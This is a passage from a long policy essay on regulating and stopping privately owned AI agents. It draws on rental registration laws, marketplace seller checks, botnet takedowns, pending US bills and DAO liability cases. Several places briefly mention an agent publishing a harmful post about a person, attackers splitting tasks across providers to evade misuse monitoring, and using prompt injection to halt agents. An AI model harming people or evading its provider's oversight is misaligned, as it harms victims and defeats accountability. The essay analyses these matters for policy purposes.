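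The number of listings fell sharply. The New York City Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Sheds Fresh Light on How Local Law 18* reports more than 38,000 active listings on a single site at the start of 2023, and 3,000 registrations two years after enforcement began. CRE Daily's *NYC Short-Term Rentals Still Down 85% Since 2023 Crackdown* compares about 23,000 listings shortly before enforcement with 3,500 registered hosts in June 2026. Neither comparison is exact, because a registration is not a listing and the register omits hosts who let rooms without registering. But Airbnb, which opposes the law, says its own listings fell by about 92%.

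It is less clear whether the law achieved its purpose. Airbnb's *New report finds NYC's short-term rental law takes toll on outer boroughs* points out that rents have kept rising and the share of empty homes has not changed. That is a fair criticism of the law as housing policy, though rents might have risen faster without it. The law is relevant to AI agents because a check by the company handling the transaction changed what thousands of small operators did.

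However, the check happens mostly at the start. RentalScaleUp's *1 in 4 Approved NYC Airbnbs Now Operates Illegally* complains that nobody continuously compares bookings with the terms of a registration. The city revoked its first 17 registrations in the year to June 2026, all for false statements in the application, according to the office's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host*. An agent can change much faster than a flat, because its owner can rewrite its instructions the day after passing a check.

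Better causal evidence comes from Chicago, which passed a registration law in June 2016 but received no data from the platforms until March 2017. In *The Effects of Short-Term Rental Regulation*, Jin, Wagman and Zhong (2024) compared Airbnb listings there with those in three other large American cities. In the two years after the law passed, Chicago's listings fell by 16.4% relative to the other cities, but the effect was statistically significant only once the platforms began sending data.

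Hosts with one or two properties began to withdraw as soon as the law passed. Hosts with three or more did so only after the platforms started sharing data, and some switched to minimum stays of 31 days or longer, which the rules did not cover. Jin and colleagues suggest that professional hosts had more knowledge and resources to get around the law. If owners of agents behave similarly, a rule enforced without shared data will mainly affect hobbyists who were willing to comply anyway.

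The European Union has had a common system for rentals since May 2026, under Regulation 2024/1028. Hosts give the authorities their identity and address and receive a number for each property. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, platforms must display the numbers, check a random sample and send data on each property every month. Those with fewer than 4,250 listings can report quarterly. Platforms have these duties only in countries that choose to register hosts, as The Brussels Times' *Online rental platforms face tougher checks as EU data-sharing laws debut* explains. The authorities can suspend a number if a host doesn't correct false or missing details, but must give reasons. They must delete a host's information within 18 months of the property leaving the register.

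### Checks on online sellers

In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act has applied since June 2023 to marketplaces where third parties sell new or unused goods. Its main purpose is to make stolen and counterfeit goods harder to sell. The duties begin when a seller makes at least 200 sales totaling $5,000 or more on one marketplace within a year. According to FTC guidance, the marketplace then has ten days to collect the seller's bank, tax and contact details and another ten to verify them. The seller must confirm these details every year. If a seller doesn't supply the information, the marketplace must send a warning and, after ten days, suspend the seller's sales.

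Sellers who take in $20,000 or more a year must also show customers their name and address. People who sell only from home can keep their street address private if customers have another way to reach them. If the marketplace collects information only to comply with this law, it may not use that information for anything else unless another law requires it.

Every listing by a high-volume seller must also give customers a way to report suspicious activity. In its first case under the law, the FTC alleged that the shopping site Temu had failed to meet this requirement, among others. Temu agreed to pay $2 million to settle the case, according to McDermott's *FTC settles INFORM Act case over online marketplace violations*.

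### Safeguards when a platform suspends someone

Someone who works through an app can lose their income overnight if the company switches off their account, as Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) point out in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and name a contact person with the authority and training to discuss it.

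The Directive also bars platforms from using automated systems to collect data about people while they are not working or offering to work, to process their private conversations, or to infer things such as their health or political opinions.

Most of Europe doesn't have these new protections yet. Only four member states met the deadline of 2 December 2026 for putting the Directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The Directive excludes platforms whose main purpose is sharing assets, so it doesn't protect Airbnb hosts. It also wouldn't protect the owner of an AI agent that loses access to its model, because the owner is the provider's customer, not its worker.

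### What model providers already do

Model providers monitor for misuse, mostly voluntarily. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The company banned the accounts, built a detector for similar activity and gave technical details to the authorities.

Three months later, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had broken their work into small tasks that looked harmless separately, but Anthropic's staff could connect them because they all went through its service. This would have been much harder if the attackers had spread the tasks over three providers, as Rathbun's owner did for a less serious purpose.

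In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a person's government ID before using certain advanced models through its API. In February 2026 it began giving people who verify their identity more freedom to use its models for cybersecurity work. Most private owners of agents can avoid these checks by using other models.

A ban may not stop a determined person. In June 2025, OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account because of messages about violence. Its staff considered telling the police but decided that the messages did not meet the company's threshold. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then found that the killer had opened a second account, and it changed its criteria for contacting the police. This case involved a chatbot, but a provider would face the same decisions about an agent, with less time to make them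 if the agent was already acting.

### Applying the platforms' duties to AI companies

Verifying customers would be the easiest duty to transfer, since most model providers and hosts already take payments. When the duty should begin is less obvious. A threshold based on volume, like the 200 sales in the INFORM Act, suits stolen goods because a thief has to sell a lot of them, but MJ Rathbun did its damage with one post. A better trigger would be what the agent can do. A provider can often tell from the list of tools in each request whether an agent can publish, spend money or contact strangers.

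*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that financial firms carry out "Know Your Agent" checks, including who operates an agent, which legal person is responsible for it and what it may spend. Firms would have to keep checking, because an agent can change its tools or its model provider. This is sensible for payments, because a model provider can't keep monitoring an agent once the customer moves to a rival, so a payment company is sometimes better placed to do the check.

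The INFORM Act fits marketplaces for skills better than model providers. *VeriGrey* (2026) notes that anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. The second most downloaded skill there lets an agent find and add other skills by itself, so the owner may never check who wrote them. A harmful skill can affect thousands of owners. ClawHub could verify publishers only after, say, 200 people had downloaded their skills, which would exempt most volunteers, and could keep publishers' names private unless a court asked for them.

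Record-keeping needs more restraint. OpenAI's standard practice has been to keep what customers send through its API for up to 30 days to detect abuse. A victim who needs two months to identify the provider may find that the evidence is gone. Keeping everything for 18 months would preserve the evidence but create a much larger store of private emails. A provider could instead keep a short record of the account, time, model and type of action, and preserve the full text only after a specific complaint. Blycha and colleagues point out that a verifiable record of an agent's actions also protects its owner, who may need to show that they never authorised something.

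Providers should report only serious incidents, such as a break-in or a credible threat to someone's safety, and only to a public body that can act on them. Under the rental rules, a booking company can send a city every transaction because each record contains just an address, some dates and a price, but a similar report on an agent would describe its owner's life. When a researcher sends a host the address of an exposed agent, the host can warn the customer without reading any of the agent's data.

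When misuse is rare, many of the customers an automatic detector flags are innocent. Suppose a provider has one million customers with agents, of whom 100 are using them to harm others. Its detector catches 90% of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 90 harmful customers and about 1,000 innocent ones, so if the provider automatically suspended everyone flagged, it would wrongly suspend about eleven customers for every harmful one it stopped.

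This is a good reason to adopt the Platform Work Directive's rule that a human decides on suspensions. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 1,090 cases would take about 180 hours, which is manageable for a large provider. Because an agent can do a lot of damage while it waits for a reviewer, the provider could pause its dangerous actions in the meantime. The agent could still read the customer's calendar, for example, but not send payments. If the reviewer confirmed the suspension, the provider would give the customer written reasons and someone to contact, and would keep the agent's records available to both sides.

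### Privacy and dependence on a few companies

Monitoring an agent can mean monitoring a household. A ride-hailing company knows where a driver goes during working hours, but the Platform Work Directive forbids it to collect data once the driver stops working. A personal agent has no similar off-duty period, and the same conversation may contain a restaurant booking, a medical result and an argument with a landlord.

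The provider already receives all this, as supporters can point out, but receiving a message in order to answer it is different from searching it for wrongdoing. People may stop asking an agent about an illness or a lawyer if they think someone is checking. It would help to limit what the information can be used for, as the INFORM Act does, and to keep names out of public lists, as New York does in the office's *Registration and Listing Data*. Even with these limits, a law that required providers to search every conversation for any possible harm would go too far. The case for preserving records after a complaint is much stronger.

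Small owners also depend on a few companies that have their own interests. Anthropic, for example, cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw because of cost. Model providers also sell agents that compete with independent software, and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026. A legal duty to monitor would let such companies cite safety when excluding a rival's users, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was the real motive. Compliance costs would also favour the largest providers, leaving owners with fewer alternatives after a suspension.

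Written reasons and human review help less with this than with honest mistakes, because the company is still judging its own decision. An owner should be able to appeal to someone outside the company. Legislators could also give small providers lighter duties, as the European rental rules do, and let an independent identity provider carry out the checks, so that customers who changed models would not have to repeat them. Even then, the companies would have more power over private owners than they have now, which is a reason to limit compulsory monitoring to agents that can do serious harm to other people.

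Owners can also escape a provider's monitoring by downloading a model and running it at home. The most capable models need expensive computers, and many people would find the setup too much trouble. But people with something to hide have the most reason to make the effort, much as Chicago's professional landlords found ways around the rules that smaller hosts obeyed. Chicago could eventually get data on those landlords from Airbnb, but no company holds similar data on a model run at home.

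The only outside company likely to notice misconduct by those agents is the one running the service they act on. ASD's notice also advises online service providers to scan their software for weaknesses and check properly who is making a request. A booking system that prevents one customer from cancelling another's place gives the same protection whichever model sent the request. A small gym can't be expected to find such flaws by itself, so it would make more sense to give that duty to the company that supplies its booking software.

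## Who can be compelled to switch an agent off

A well-built booking system can refuse a harmful request, but the agent that sent it keeps running and can try elsewhere. Someone who is able to stop the agent may have neither the right nor a duty to do so. A security researcher who finds an OpenClaw control panel open to the internet might be able to log in and stop the agent, but has no right to and would risk prosecution under the CFAA. A host can switch off a customer's machine, and most contracts allow it, but the host usually has no duty to act until a court or public authority orders it to. MJ Rathbun's owner was able and entitled to stop the agent after the attack on Scott Shambaugh, but no court had ordered the owner to.

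### Points of control

A point of control is a place in the chain from the owner to the affected service where someone can stop the agent. The most obvious is the owner, because only the owner can reliably end the scheduled tasks and delete any copies. In the United States, a victim would ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, usually for up to 14 days, if the victim shows that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. An owner who disobeys can be fined or jailed for contempt of court. The EU leaves such orders to national law. In Germany, a court can punish disobedience with a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention.

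Shambaugh might not have got such an order even if he had known the owner's name. American courts rarely forbid speech before they have decided that it is defamatory. A judge could more easily order an owner to stop an agent from cancelling other people's bookings, because that is conduct rather than speech.

The host is next in the chain. An American injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knowingly helps the defendant break it, but it is debatable whether a host helps just by continuing to rent out a server. Claimants can therefore ask for a separate order under the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to make their decisions effective. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on the Act to uphold an order that a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two lines. The company had done nothing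 wrong, but it was closely connected to the matter and helping was little burden.

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves national courts and authorities free to order a host to end an infringement. A host that receives an order against illegal content must report how it responded. The EU wrote this law with posts and web pages in mind, and it is unclear whether an agent's files would count as content. Switching off a server also stops everything else on it, and an owner who kept a copy of the agent's files can restart it on another server within the hour.

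Hosts can face criminal charges themselves. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that in May the Dutch authorities seized 800 servers and arrested the co-owners of two hosting companies, accusing them of illegally making resources available to organisations under EU sanctions. Sanctions law is of little use against an ordinary hobbyist, who isn't on a sanctions list.

A model provider can stop an agent by refusing its requests, since the software then has no model to choose its next step. Providers suspend accounts for misuse voluntarily, but an American victim who wanted to compel a suspension would have to sue the provider or rely on the All Writs Act again. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines for refusing. That affects every customer of the model, so it is far too broad a measure for stopping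 one agent. National authorities can also order risky AI systems off the market, though the Act's exclusion for personal use probably protects a hobbyist from such an order. Owners can avoid both a suspension and a provider's monitoring by switching to another provider or running a downloaded model.

Domain companies control web addresses, and American prosecutors with a warrant can seize any domain registered in the United States. In March 2026 they seized a few dozen from SocksEscort, a service that exploited thousands of hijacked home routers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware*. In the EU, consumer protection authorities can have a domain deleted as a last resort, but only when a trader has broken consumer law. Losing a domain would take an agent's blog offline, but the agent could keep working.

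Payment companies can cut off the money that pays for the model and server. The US Supreme Court held in *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999) that federal courts generally may not freeze a defendant's assets just to secure a future award of damages. In the EU, by contrast, claimants can ask for a European Account Preservation Order to freeze a bank account in another member state. In either place, the agent would keep running until its prepaid credit ran out.

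Finally, the service on which the agent acts can block its account at once without going to court, though this does not stop the agent on other services. Compelling a reluctant service is hard in the United States, where federal law protects websites from most liability for what their users post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer had won a defamation case against a former client and obtained an order for the review site Yelp to remove the client's reviews, but California's Supreme Court ruled that Yelp did not have to obey. So even winning a case against Rathbun's owner might not have forced GitHub to remove the post. European courts have more power. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court could order Facebook to remove a defamatory post about an Austrian politician, along with identical copies.

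### Court orders against botnets

All these instruments were designed for one defendant or one company at a time. If the same fault affected thousands of agents, a court could not hear thousands of cases before the harm was done. The closest precedent for acting on so many owners at once is the response to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that a criminal controls. The computers' owners are usually innocent and don't know anything is wrong.

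Microsoft pioneered the use of civil courts against botnets. In February 2010 a federal judge in Virginia granted it a restraining order that cut off 277 domains criminals used to control Waledac, a spam botnet. The order stopped the infected computers from receiving instructions but did not otherwise affect them. In 2011 Microsoft brought an action against another spam botnet, Rustock, and shared what it had learned with the FBI.

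This method went wrong in June 2014. No-IP, a small company in Nevada, gave people a fixed web address for a home computer or camera whose internet address kept changing. Criminals also used the service. Microsoft persuaded a federal judge to give it control of 23 No-IP domains before the company had a chance to object. Microsoft meant to block about 18,000 malicious addresses and let the rest through, but its systems failed to handle the traffic. No-IP said 1.8 million customers lost service. Microsoft blamed a technical error, returned the domains within days and later accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals.

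In April 2011, the FBI sent commands to victims' own computers for the first time, to stop Coreflood, malware that stole banking passwords. The government sued 13 unnamed defendants in Connecticut and obtained a restraining order and control of 29 domains (Krebs on Security, 2011). When an infected computer contacted what had been the criminals' server, a substitute server sent the malware a command to stop. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains that this worked because Coreflood was old. Many newer botnets check that a command comes from their real controller.

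The commands did not uninstall Coreflood, according to CIO's *Court order cripples Coreflood botnet, says FBI*, so it restarted whenever the computer did. But requests from infected computers fell from about 800,000 on 13 April to fewer than 100,000 on 22 April. The number of infected computers may have been lower, since one machine could send several requests a day, according to eWeek's *Microsoft, FBI Reprogram Botnet to Remove Coreflood Permanently*. The FBI asked internet access companies to notify their customers, and owners who wanted to keep Coreflood running could opt out. The FBI later removed the malware from about 19,000 computers with their owners' written consent, Krebs on Security reported.

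### Rule 41 and the removal of malware

Coreflood was a civil case, partly because a criminal warrant would have been awkward. A federal judge could generally authorise a search only within their own district, one of 94. In December 2016 an amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure relaxed this limit. A judge may now authorise remote access to computers elsewhere if somebody has used technology to hide the computers' location, or, in a hacking investigation, if the hackers have damaged computers in at least five districts without authorisation. Officers must make reasonable efforts to give the owner a paper or electronic copy of the warrant. Senator Ron Wyden objected that a single judge could now approve the hacking of thousands of innocent people's computers, but Congress let the change take effect.

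European police went further in January 2021 with Emotet, malware that criminals used to install other malware. Authorities in eight countries took over its servers, each under its own law. The German federal police prepared an update that cut infected machines off from the criminals, and sent it out through the seized servers, including to computers in the United States. On 25 April the update uninstalled Emotet. Some German lawyers questioned what law allowed the police to alter the computers of people who had done nothing wrong. To tell the victims, the Dutch police set up a web page where people could check their email address, and the FBI gave 4.3 million addresses to Have I Been Pwned, a site that warns people about stolen data. In November 2021, criminals rebuilt Emotet using computers infected with other malware.

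The PlugX operation shows how the amended Rule 41 works. PlugX was spying software that Chinese state-backed hackers had put on Windows computers, many of them in homes. French police and the security company Sekoia.io found a command that made it delete itself. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* describes nine warrants from one district in Pennsylvania, which allowed the FBI to clean about 4,258 American computers and networks. The FBI first confirmed in tests that the command did not affect anything else on a computer. Rule 41 gives officers at most 14 days to carry out a warrant, which is presumably why the FBI needed nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025.

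Officials were able to delay public disclosure from August until January, according to The Record's *DOJ deletes China-linked PlugX malware off more than 4,200 US computers*, and only then did the FBI notify owners through their internet providers. Secrecy makes sense when a warning would let spies move their operation, but it would be much harder to justify for an ordinary fault in an agent, which the owner could help correct.

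### Operations in 2026

In April 2026, the FBI changed settings on home and small-office routers in more than 23 states. Russian military intelligence had altered the routers so that it could send selected users to fake login pages. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*, a court in Pennsylvania authorised commands that collected evidence, restored the correct settings and blocked the hackers' way in. Owners could undo the FBI's changes with the reset button, and their internet companies were to tell them about the operation.

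In *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*, the US Department of Justice announced that an earlier operation, in January 2024, had neutralised a network of hundreds of hijacked routers used by the same intelligence service. By 2026 the service had obtained passwords for thousands of others worldwide. Cleaning a device doesn't remove the weakness that made it easy to attack. After a 2022 operation, the department told owners in *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet* that they still had to repair the weakness themselves.

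Two operations involved hijacked websites, whose owners had more to lose than most router owners if a clean-up caused damage. In June, investigators cleaned 14,971 sites that had shown visitors fake software updates. The sites belonged to businesses such as restaurants and car repair shops, according to the blog Security Point Break (2026). In November, the FBI and its partners removed Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers, some of which ran hijacked websites. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that they acted with court authorisation and also seized domains. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks infected machines, helped internet companies notify victims.

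Companies do much of the work in these operations. For help with an action against several botnets in March, the US Department of Justice (2026) thanked hosts such as Amazon Web Services and DigitalOcean, the payment company PayPal and a nonprofit that takes over abused domains. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Google worked with the FBI in July against NetNut, a network that sent traffic through hijacked devices. In Europe, each country still has to authorize action. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) lists authorities from eight countries that took part in one week of action in June.

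The 2026 takedown of Sality was surprising because the botnet had survived since 2003 by having no central server to seize. Infected computers passed commands to one another instead. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, explains that the security company CrowdStrike attacked each computer's list of other infected machines and tricked the network into permanently cutting those machines off from the criminal who controlled them. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* counts more than 15,000 infected machines, a small remnant of the 11 million infected over the years.

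The operation isolated these computers but did not clean them. The US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* mentions seizures of domains in the United States and action against others in Europe, but no warrant covering the victims' machines. Shadowserver again had to find the owners through their internet companies.

### A Dutch experiment with quarantine

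Notifying owners is useful only if they act. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested this at a European internet provider with several million customers. Some customers had devices infected with Mirai, malware that hijacks poorly protected equipment such as cameras and routers.

The company put customers with infected devices in quarantine. They could still reach 41 approved sites, including webmail, online banking, security tools and a forum for elderly people. If they tried to open any other web page, they saw a notice about the infection and advice on removing it. A customer could leave by filling in a form that said how they had fixed the problem, but anyone quarantined twice within 30 days had to ask the company's staff instead. The company released everyone after 30 days, even those who had done nothing about the infection.

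The study covered 220 customers. In its randomised part, some were quarantined, some got only an email and a control group got no notice. Among quarantined customers, 92% of infections disappeared within 14 days. Email alone made no observable difference. But 58% to 74% of infections also disappeared in the control group and in two other networks where customers got no notice, probably because Mirai does not survive a restart. The benefit of quarantine was therefore between 18 and 34 percentage points.

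Many customers fixed the problem without understanding it. Some, for example, ran antivirus software on a PC when the infected device was a camera. Only 5% of those who had removed Mirai caught it again within five months, although similar devices in the laboratory caught it within minutes. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also doubted that many internet companies would adopt quarantine, because the companies have little incentive to pay for it.

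The companion study *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) is closer to the situation of agent owners, because it dealt with badly configured servers that no criminal had hijacked. It found that 87% of quarantined customers fixed the fault, compared with 76% of those who got only an email and just over half of those who heard nothing. An email can evidently work for some faults, and when the harm is minor, an extra 11 percentage points may not justify cutting a family off from most of the internet.

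### Ten thousand agents with one faulty add-on

Suppose 10,000 agents use the same skill for chasing unpaid invoices. After a bad update, each agent sends 50 emails a day demanding money from people who owe nothing, for a total of 500,000 emails a day. The skill's author doesn't answer messages.

Email companies could act first, within hours, by filtering out the demands. This wouldn't stop any agents, but if the filter caught 90% of the emails, only 50,000 a day would get through. It would also block some genuine invoices. The other parties could then act in the order shown below, starting with those who can stop the most agents with the least damage to anyone else. The numbers are invented.

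| Who acts | What they do | Agents stopped | Agents left | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace for skills | Replaces the skill with a harmless version | 6,000 | 4,000 | Owners cannot chase real debts |
| Model providers | Refuse requests that contain the skill's text | 3,000 | 1,000 | Researchers studying the fault get refusals too |
| Hosts | Switch off rented machines | 400 | 600 | Websites on the same machines go offline |
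| Internet access companies | Quarantine homes until the owner removes the skill | 480 | 120 | Whole households lose most of the internet |
| Courts | Issue orders against the remaining owners | Up to 120 | 0 or more | Legal costs, and mistakes about who is responsible |

The marketplace's step reaches only agents that install updates automatically. WordPress, the software behind many small websites, set a precedent for it in February 2022, when its maintainers pushed a security update for UpdraftPlus, an add-on with about three million users, without waiting for the owners to install it. The providers' step works because agent software sends the skill's directions to the model when it uses the skill. The step leaves the agent free to do its other work. Blocking every request from OpenClaw would be simpler, but would repeat the No-IP mistake on a larger scale.

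After the first two steps and the email filter, about 5,000 false demands a day still arrive, 99% fewer than before. For unwanted emails, it would be reasonable to stop there and send the remaining 1,000 owners a warning. If the skill were emptying bank accounts, the hosts and internet companies should act on the first day, even if that took websites offline.

No law clearly requires any of these companies to do this. Each might wait for another to go first, since a company that acted alone would face complaints from its customers. A legislature could require the marketplace and the providers to respond within a day to a warning from a national cybersecurity agency, and protect them from claims if they followed it carefully. The warning should name the skill and the version, so that companies have no excuse for blocking anything else.

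### Where the comparison with botnets fails

Few people would have opted out of the Coreflood operation, since nobody wants malware that steals their banking passwords. Router owners likewise have no reason to undo the FBI's repair with the reset button. But the owners of an agent chose to install it and may depend on it for income, so they may have good reason to restart it, and could do so in minutes. A mass stop would therefore last only if the owners agreed with it or a court forbade each of them to restart their agent.

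Owners also deserve a hearing, which botnet takedowns mostly don't provide. A freelancer whose agent answers customers could lose work because of a mistake like Microsoft's. If the harm is gradual, owners should get a warning and a few days to respond before anyone stops their agents. In an emergency, the hearing can take place afterwards, but it should be prompt.

The amended Rule 41 might not apply either. It covers computers that somebody has damaged without authorisation, whereas the owners in the example installed the skill themselves and its author made an honest mistake. If the author had hidden malicious code in the skill, the agents would be much more like a botnet, and a judge might well grant the warrant.

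Many agents also lack anything like Coreflood's control server. Each OpenClaw owner instructs their own agent, and no server gives orders to all of them. Sality was vulnerable even without a central server, because CrowdStrike could exploit the lists that infected machines kept of one another, but independent agents normally keep no such lists. Police with a warrant could in theory use prompt injection, publishing a hidden instruction to stop on pages that the agents read. This would be unreliable, because model providers train their models to ignore such text, and it might stop agents that had nothing to do with the case.

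Unlike Sality's machines, most agents depend on an outside company, the model provider, for every step. A few providers acting together could therefore stop most of the agents in the example without touching anyone's computer, which is a good reason to start with providers instead of warrants. Providers cannot stop an agent whose owner runs a downloaded model at home. That would take action by the host or the internet company, or a court order naming the owner.

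### The Stop Rogue AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

The Stop Rogue AI Act, the September 2026 bill on agents inside organisations' networks, mainly directs NIST to write guidance for organisations. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, sponsored it. Gottheimer told IANS that it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", but the bill would do much less than that.

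According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would cover how to keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and operates each one, and watch for prompt injection, data theft and other behaviour outside approved limits. They would also cover how to deny or revoke an agent's access at any time. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, says they should also include tamper-proof logs. NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write the standards.

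The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and their contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks, Infoblox and GoDaddy, which sell network security or domain services and could gain business from such standards. Organisations still need to know what is running on their networks, so this commercial interest is no reason to dismiss the bill.

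A private owner would have no duties under the bill. If an employee brought a personal agent to work, an employer that followed the standards could find it and cut off its access to the office network, but the agent would keep running at home. A service such as GitHub could also adopt the standards and demand to know who operates an agent before giving it access, though the bill would not require this. Doing so might have kept Rathbun off GitHub or led Shambaugh to its owner.

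The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order large AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. Lieu's office says the thresholds are more than $100 million in computing power to develop a system and at least $500 million in annual revenue from it. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

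Small owners fall far below these thresholds, but the bill would affect them as customers. It would require the companies to be able to suspend accounts, cut off users and stop a whole model. An order to stop a whole model would also halt every harmless agent that relied on it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports similar concerns about businesses that depend on a model to operate. An order limited to a group of accounts or a faulty skill would do far less damage and be more useful against privately run agents.

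Sabin notes that AI bills have made little progress in this Congress, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the chance of any AI safety law passing before the November election might be remote. Unless Congress passes them first, both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

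## Agents owned by cooperatives, online collectives and companies

An order to stop an agent has to go to someone who can carry it out. If one person owns the agent, it is easy to decide who should receive the order. But suppose 500 people each put $100 into an agent that buys and resells second-hand cameras, and share the profit. One member wrote its instructions, another rents the server, a third holds the passwords, and the rest vote in an online forum on what it should do next. One night the agent sends so many requests to a small auction site that the site goes offline for a week, which costs its owner $1 million.

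The group as a whole is the agent's keeper, because its members together pay for the agent, take the profit and control what it does. But the site's owner can't tell from that whom to sue, or who has to switch the agent off.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Blaming the most senior official can mean blaming someone who had little to do with the decision, while blaming the organisation holds no individual responsible. Thompson argued that officials are personally responsible for what they contributed, unless they acted under compulsion or in ignorance that was not their fault. He rejected the excuse that somebody else would have done the same.

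In the camera group, the member who told the agent to check prices as often as possible contributed a lot to the harm. So did anyone who noticed the auction site slowing down and kept quiet. Someone who paid $100 and never opened the forum contributed only money. If members had voted 300 to 40 for faster checks, no single vote would have changed the result, but on Thompson's view the 300 would still share responsibility.

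A victim can hardly be expected to sort 500 strangers this way. The law mostly avoids this problem because the group's legal form determines who pays, regardless of what each member did.

Shared ownership also makes an agent harder to stop. If the group's rules require a week's notice before a vote, an agent that is overloading a website could continue for that week. A group can avoid this delay by letting any of several named members stop the agent immediately and requiring a vote only to restart it.

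### Partnerships, cooperatives, companies and DAOs

In most American states, people who run a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they never signed anything or meant to form a partnership. Each partner can owe all of the partnership's debts, although a creditor usually has to use up the partnership's own assets first. A partner who pays more than their share can reclaim the excess from the others. Neighbours who share an agent to book a tennis court are not partners, because they aren't running a business. They are generally liable only for what they personally did or authorised.

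A registered cooperative is a business that its members own and control, usually with one vote each however much money they put in. In Britain, members risk only the value of their shares. German law lets a cooperative's rules require members to pay in more if it becomes insolvent, either up to a fixed sum or without limit. Shareholders in a limited company risk only what they invested, and their votes usually depend on how many shares they hold. Cooperatives and companies both have a registered address where a claimant can deliver court papers.

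Some online groups form a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), which holds assets and makes decisions through code on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Members vote with digital tokens and often use pseudonyms. An unregistered DAO may legally be a partnership. Since July 2021, Wyoming has allowed DAOs to register as a type of limited liability company. A registered DAO must have a representative in the state to receive court papers and must identify the code that manages it, but its members' names can stay off the public record. Tennessee has a similar law.

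### How American courts reached two DAOs

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran a company whose software let people place leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. In August 2021 the company handed control of the software to a group of token holders, which later took the name Ooki DAO. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, settled with the two founders and their company for $250,000 in September 2022. It also sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform.

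Ooki DAO had no office or officers, so the CFTC submitted the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its forum. The judge, William Orrick, accepted this, partly because members were discussing the case in the forum. After several cryptocurrency organisations objected, he also had the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner as identifiable token holders.

Nobody appeared in court for Ooki DAO, so in June 2023 Judge Orrick entered a default judgment that imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the DAO's website to close. *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* shows that a claimant can sue a group with no address, but it is weak authority on members' liability because nobody defended the case and the penalty was against the DAO itself.

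The CFTC defined the DAO as the token holders who had voted on how to run it. Summer Mersinger, one of its commissioners, dissented, partly because she thought this definition would discourage people from taking part. Her objection would also apply to the camera group, since voting even to slow the agent down would place a member in the liable group, and ignoring every vote would keep a member out of it.

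*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) dealt more directly with members' liability. Lido's software lets people pool cryptocurrency to earn rewards. Andrew Samuels lost money on Lido's tokens and claimed that the DAO should have registered them as securities. Judge Vince Chhabria held that, on the facts Samuels alleged, Lido was a general partnership under California law. He let the claims continue against three investment firms (Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly) because Samuels had plausibly alleged that they helped run Lido. He dismissed the claim against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not plausibly alleged that it did so. The ruling did not decide whether anyone owed money.

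*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), which involved the same DAO under its earlier name, is the closest case to one in which an agent's victim sues the group that owns it. A thief stole about $55 million after a developer fell for a fraudulent email, and users who lost money claimed that the DAO had been careless about security. A federal judge in California accepted that the token holders could be partners and let the negligence claim proceed. In both partnership cases, the claimants named founders or investment firms, who are easier to find than token holders who use pseudonyms.

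### Who pays the $1 million

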